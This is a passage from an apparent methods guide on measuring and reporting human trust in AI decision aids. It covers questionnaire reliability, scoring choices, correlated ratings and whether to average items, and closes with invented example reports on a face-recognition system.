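| How does use differ between people who differ on one rating but not the others? | Full regression | Wide intervals that ignore random error in the ratings |
| Does the system change reactions? | Separate models with a correction, or one multivariate model | Corrections can hide real effects, and a multivariate test doesn't show which rating changed |
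| Does a general attitude predict use? | Planned average or common factor | Hides differences between the ratings |
| Do general and specific attitudes both matter? | Bifactor model | Fits too easily |
| Does trust add anything beyond credibility? | Structural equation model | Needs many people and depends on assumptions about error |
| How much does each rating contribute? | Commonality or dominance analysis | Results change with the choice of ratings and do not show causes |
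| Who will use the system? | Ridge regression | Biased coefficients |
| Does changing one judgement change use? | Experiment | Information about one quality may change several ratings |

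## What should a study report about its measures and analysis?

Many studies of trust in AI don't give readers enough information to judge their questionnaires. In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2021), Vereschak and colleagues reviewed 83 papers on AI systems that help people make decisions. In 32 of the papers, researchers measured trust with several questions, and in 19 of those they had changed an existing questionnaire. Eight of the 19 papers did not describe the changes, and none tested whether the new version still worked. Twenty-four papers used a single question about trust. The review checked 34 papers for statistics such as reliability, and only 14 reported any.

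Scharowski and colleagues repeat a review's estimate that more than half of publications alter their questionnaires. The estimate is based on 19 of 32 papers, all published before ChatGPT was released. Reporting errors are easy to make, and even this review, which is about reporting, gives the number of papers with altered questionnaires as 19 in one sentence and 16 in another.

Two other reviews from the same period reached similar conclusions. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers most often wrote their own trust measures, many with only one item. *Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Ueno, Sawa and colleagues, 2022) called most of the work "under-theorized and under-reported". "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a person secretly plays the AI, omitted details especially often.

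More recent reviews still find little agreement on what to measure. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) found many different definitions and questionnaires in 45 journal articles. The review included only articles that measured trust with more than one item, so its sample probably makes the field look better than it is. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, found that researchers confuse measuring people's trust with measuring whether a system deserves it.

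A single question can be enough to measure trust. *Sensitivity of trust scales in the face of errors* (2022) compared one trust item with two longer questionnaires in a simulated COVID-19 triage task, and the single item detected clear losses of trust about as well as the questionnaires did. A researcher who uses one question should still print it and explain why one was enough.

### How one set of answers can give several results

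Flake and Fried (2020), in *Measurement Schmeasurement*, use the term "questionable measurement practices" for decisions that raise doubts about whether a measure is valid. Some researchers mislead on purpose, but many simply leave out information. Flake and Fried cite a check of 433 scales in a leading psychology journal, which found no stated source for 40% of the scales, no number of items for 19% and no response scale for 9%.

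Researchers have more choices in how to score a measure than readers usually realise. Flake and Fried point out that a 10-item questionnaire can be totalled in 1,023 ways, because a researcher can include or leave out each item (2¹⁰ − 1). For the 12 items of the Jian scale, the number is 4,095. In practice, researchers scored one laboratory task for measuring aggression in more than 150 ways across 130 publications.

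The two versions of Facewise show how much such choices can matter. All four of these scores are reasonable ways to test whether officers reacted better to the version built to score high on MAST:

| Score | *p* |
|---|---|
| Jian scale | 0.023 |
| Chancey and colleagues' scale | 0.188 |
| Average of the two trust scales | about 0.06 |
| Average of all five ratings, with risk reversed | about 0.04 |

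The last two values are estimates that assume the two trust scales correlate at 0.8 within each group and the five ratings correlate at 0.62 on average. Salehi and colleagues reported every rating, so readers can see that the evidence is mixed. Reporting only the first row would have given readers the opposite impression from reporting only the second.

Choosing a score after seeing the results also produces false findings. Suppose the two versions of Facewise were identical, and a researcher reported whichever of the five ratings differed significantly. With the same average correlation of 0.62, at least one rating would differ significantly about 16% of the time, compared with 5% with a single test.

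Registering a study in advance prevents this only if the registration is specific and the researcher follows it. Flake and Fried cite an analysis in which about a third of registrations for clinical trials in psychology lacked specific information about measurement. In another analysis, researchers had changed the main outcome of nearly a third of 89,204 registered studies after registering them.

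### What to report

Flake and Fried recommend that researchers define the construct, justify the measure, describe it, explain the scoring, and disclose any changes or newly written items. Studies with correlated ratings need to report some further details:

| What to report | Doubt it settles |
|---|---|
| Definition of each construct, exact items, and every change of wording with the reason | Whether "trust" means an attitude, perceived trustworthiness or something else |
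| Order and timing of the questions | Whether earlier answers or decisions could have influenced later ones |
| Response scale, scoring and treatment of negative items | What a high score means, and whether it is comparable with scores from other studies |
| Reliability of each score, with a confidence interval | How much of the score is random error |
| Averages, standard deviations and all correlations, overall and within each condition | Whether pooling good and bad systems created the correlations |
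| VIFs | Whether collinearity explains a wide confidence interval |
| Reason for the analysis, and whether the researcher chose it before seeing the data | Whether the results influenced the choice |
| For components: variables entered, standardisation, eigenvalues, loadings and the rule for how many to keep | Whether someone else would get the same components |
| Results of at least one other reasonable analysis | Whether the conclusion depends on the method |
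| Data and code | Whether the calculations are correct |

A study should report its exact items because the name of a score can be misleading. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), the "trust" score combines ratings of believability, accuracy, trustworthiness, bias and completeness, all taken from earlier work on message credibility. The score is reliable, with alphas above 0.87, but many other researchers would call it credibility. Readers can see this only because the paper lists the items.

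Irons and colleagues also made their choices easy to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), they printed the three S-TIAS items, so readers can see that they changed "I am confident in the AI assistant" to "I was confident in the AI tool". They named the two workload items they dropped, on physical demand and time pressure, and explained that neither was relevant to checking an AI's answers.

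An unclear response scale can make an average impossible to interpret. The appendix of *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) describes "5-point" items that run from 1 to 7, but lists answers numbered from 5 to 1. An average of 4.2 would be 80% of the way up a scale from 1 to 5, but only 53% of the way up one from 1 to 7.

Researchers who use the Jian scale also need to report how they scored its five negative items. According to Scharowski and colleagues, some researchers reverse these items and calculate one trust score, while others calculate separate scores for trust and distrust. If a paper reports only "the average on the Jian scale", readers can't tell which method was used, or whether the researcher forgot to reverse the items.

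A study should report a confidence interval with each reliability estimate, because estimates from small samples are uncertain. Among the 23 analysts who tested READIT, for example, the Jian scale had an alpha of 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.86 to 0.96. Random error could therefore make up between 4% and 14% of the variance in their scores.

The correlation matrix is probably the most useful entry in the table. With the correlations, standard deviations and number of participants, a reader can run an ordinary regression on the ratings, calculate the VIFs or extract the principal components without seeing individual answers. The matrix is therefore also a good substitute for the data when researchers can't share it, for instance because the participants are 23 government analysts whose colleagues might recognise them.

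Readers also need the correlations within each condition, to check for the effects of pooling.

Readers learn very little from the share of variance that principal components explain. If a study doesn't state its rule for choosing the number of components, the researcher may have picked the number that gave a more interesting result. Readers also need the component weights, and the average and standard deviation of each measure, to apply the components to new data.

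A second analysis shows how far a result depends on the method. Kim and colleagues tested whether the effect of AI monitoring on people's willingness to use the human expert again depended on both the setting (medicine or academic advising) and whether the expert made errors:

| Analysis | *p* |
|---|---|
| Analysis of variance, their main method | 0.054 |
| Test that allows some groups' answers to vary more than others' | 0.044 |
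| Model that treats the seven answers as ordered categories | 0.005 |

The third analysis is well justified because the step from 1 to 2 on a likelihood scale may not equal the step from 6 to 7. If Kim and colleagues had reported only that analysis, the evidence would have looked strong. They reported all three results and called the finding exploratory, which is reasonable because they had not planned the other two analyses in advance.

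Open data and code let readers correct mistakes that they could only suspect from a published table, such as the impossible slope for perceived risk in the MAST study. The shared data should include the answers to every item, because readers can't tell from a final trust score alone whether the researcher dropped any items.

### Should items that agree closely become one score?

Kim and colleagues asked people to rate the medical technician on three trust items: whether the technician is trustworthy, whether relying on the technician gives them a good feeling, and whether they can trust the information the technician presents. Alpha was 0.945 for ratings of the technician, 0.958 for the AI, and 0.963 for the technician and AI as a team. Most researchers would have averaged the items, but Kim and colleagues analysed each one separately to avoid merging ideas that they consider distinct.

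The usual case for averaging appears in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. They write that combining items reduces random error and the number of tests, which makes chance findings less likely. They averaged the items on the human adviser's expertise, integrity and benevolence, but reported the three trust items separately.

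Razin and Feigh's advice also supports averaging the items, or even dropping one, because they consider an alpha above 0.95 a sign of redundancy. An alpha of 0.945 for three items implies an average correlation of about 0.85, which means that two items typically share roughly 72% of their variance.

*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) compares a model with separate factors for an AI's benevolence and integrity to one that combines them. The two models fitted almost equally well, and the separate factors correlated at 0.966, so the researchers combined them. These results are better evidence for combining the factors than a high alpha would be, because alpha counts everything that items do not share as error and so can't show whether the unshared part is noise or a distinct opinion.

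A high alpha can lead researchers to merge scales they should keep apart. Flake and Fried cite a review of 500 measures in which researchers had created 18 by combining two separate measures and justified this by alpha. Twelve trust items and three credibility items with an average inter-item correlation of 0.5 would together have an alpha of 0.94, but this would not show that credibility is part of trust.

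The best argument for keeping the items apart is that something may affect one more than another, even if people's answers usually agree. The way AI entered the technician's work had a different result for each item:

| Item | *F* | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| The technician is trustworthy | 2.95 | 0.055 |
| Good feeling when relying on the technician | 8.24 | below 0.001 |
| Can trust the technician's information | 4.99 | 0.008 |

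The *F* values allow a rough test of whether the effects differ, which these *p*-values alone do not show. If the first two items correlate at 0.85 within groups, the difference between their effects has a *p*-value of at most about 0.013. Multiplied by three, for the three pairs of items, it is still just below 0.05. The design therefore probably affected how comfortable people felt more than how trustworthy they considered the technician.

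The published figures for the first and third items are compatible with equal effects. But a reader who sees three separate *p*-values could easily conclude that the design changed trust in the technician's information and not how trustworthy the technician seemed.

If the design affected all three items in the same pattern, a test of their average would have given a *p*-value of about 0.004. The average would have been a simpler way to show that the design influenced trust in the technician, but it would have hidden the difference between comfort and trustworthiness.

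Reducing random error is a weak reason to average the three items here. At an average correlation of 0.85, a single item contains at most about 15% random error, compared with 5.5% for the average of all three. The number of tests is a bigger concern, since three items for each of three targets give nine outcomes.

Kim and colleagues were right to keep the items available for separate analysis, and they disclosed and explained the choice. Flake and Fried count a switch from averages to single items as a change that researchers must declare. The study would have been better if it had also reported the average and tested directly whether the effects differed between items. Researchers who plan to do both don't have to decide beforehand whether the items measure one thing or several.

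### The same result, reported badly and well

Both of these reports describe the same invented data. As in an earlier example, 146 officers rated their trust in Facewise, its credibility and their willingness to use it again. The first report is poor:

> Trust was the key driver of willingness to use Facewise (β = 0.56, *p* < 0.001), whereas credibility had no effect (*p* = 0.62).

The second is much better:

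> Twelve Jian items, five of them reversed, measured trust (α = 0.94, 95% CI 0.92 to 0.95), and three items measured credibility (α = 0.92, 0.89 to 0.94). Willingness to use Facewise correlated at 0.60 with trust and at 0.50 with credibility. Trust and credibility correlated at 0.80. In the preregistered regression (*n* = 146, VIF = 2.8), the standardised coefficient was 0.56 for trust (0.34 to 0.78) and 0.06 for credibility (−0.16 to 0.28). Correcting both ratings for unreliability changed the coefficients to 0.66 and −0.04. A single average of the two ratings explained 34% of the variance in willingness, and the regression explained 36%.

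The word "driver" in the poor version implies a cause, which ratings that officers gave in a single session can't establish. "No effect" is also wrong, because the interval for credibility includes values up to 0.28, half the estimate for trust. The poor version also omits the correlation of 0.50, so readers don't learn that officers who find Facewise more credible are considerably more willing to use it.

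The better version is several times as long. If a journal has a strict word limit, the researcher could move the reliabilities and corrected coefficients to an appendix. The three correlations and two intervals should stay in the main text, because without them readers are likely to conclude that credibility doesn't matter.
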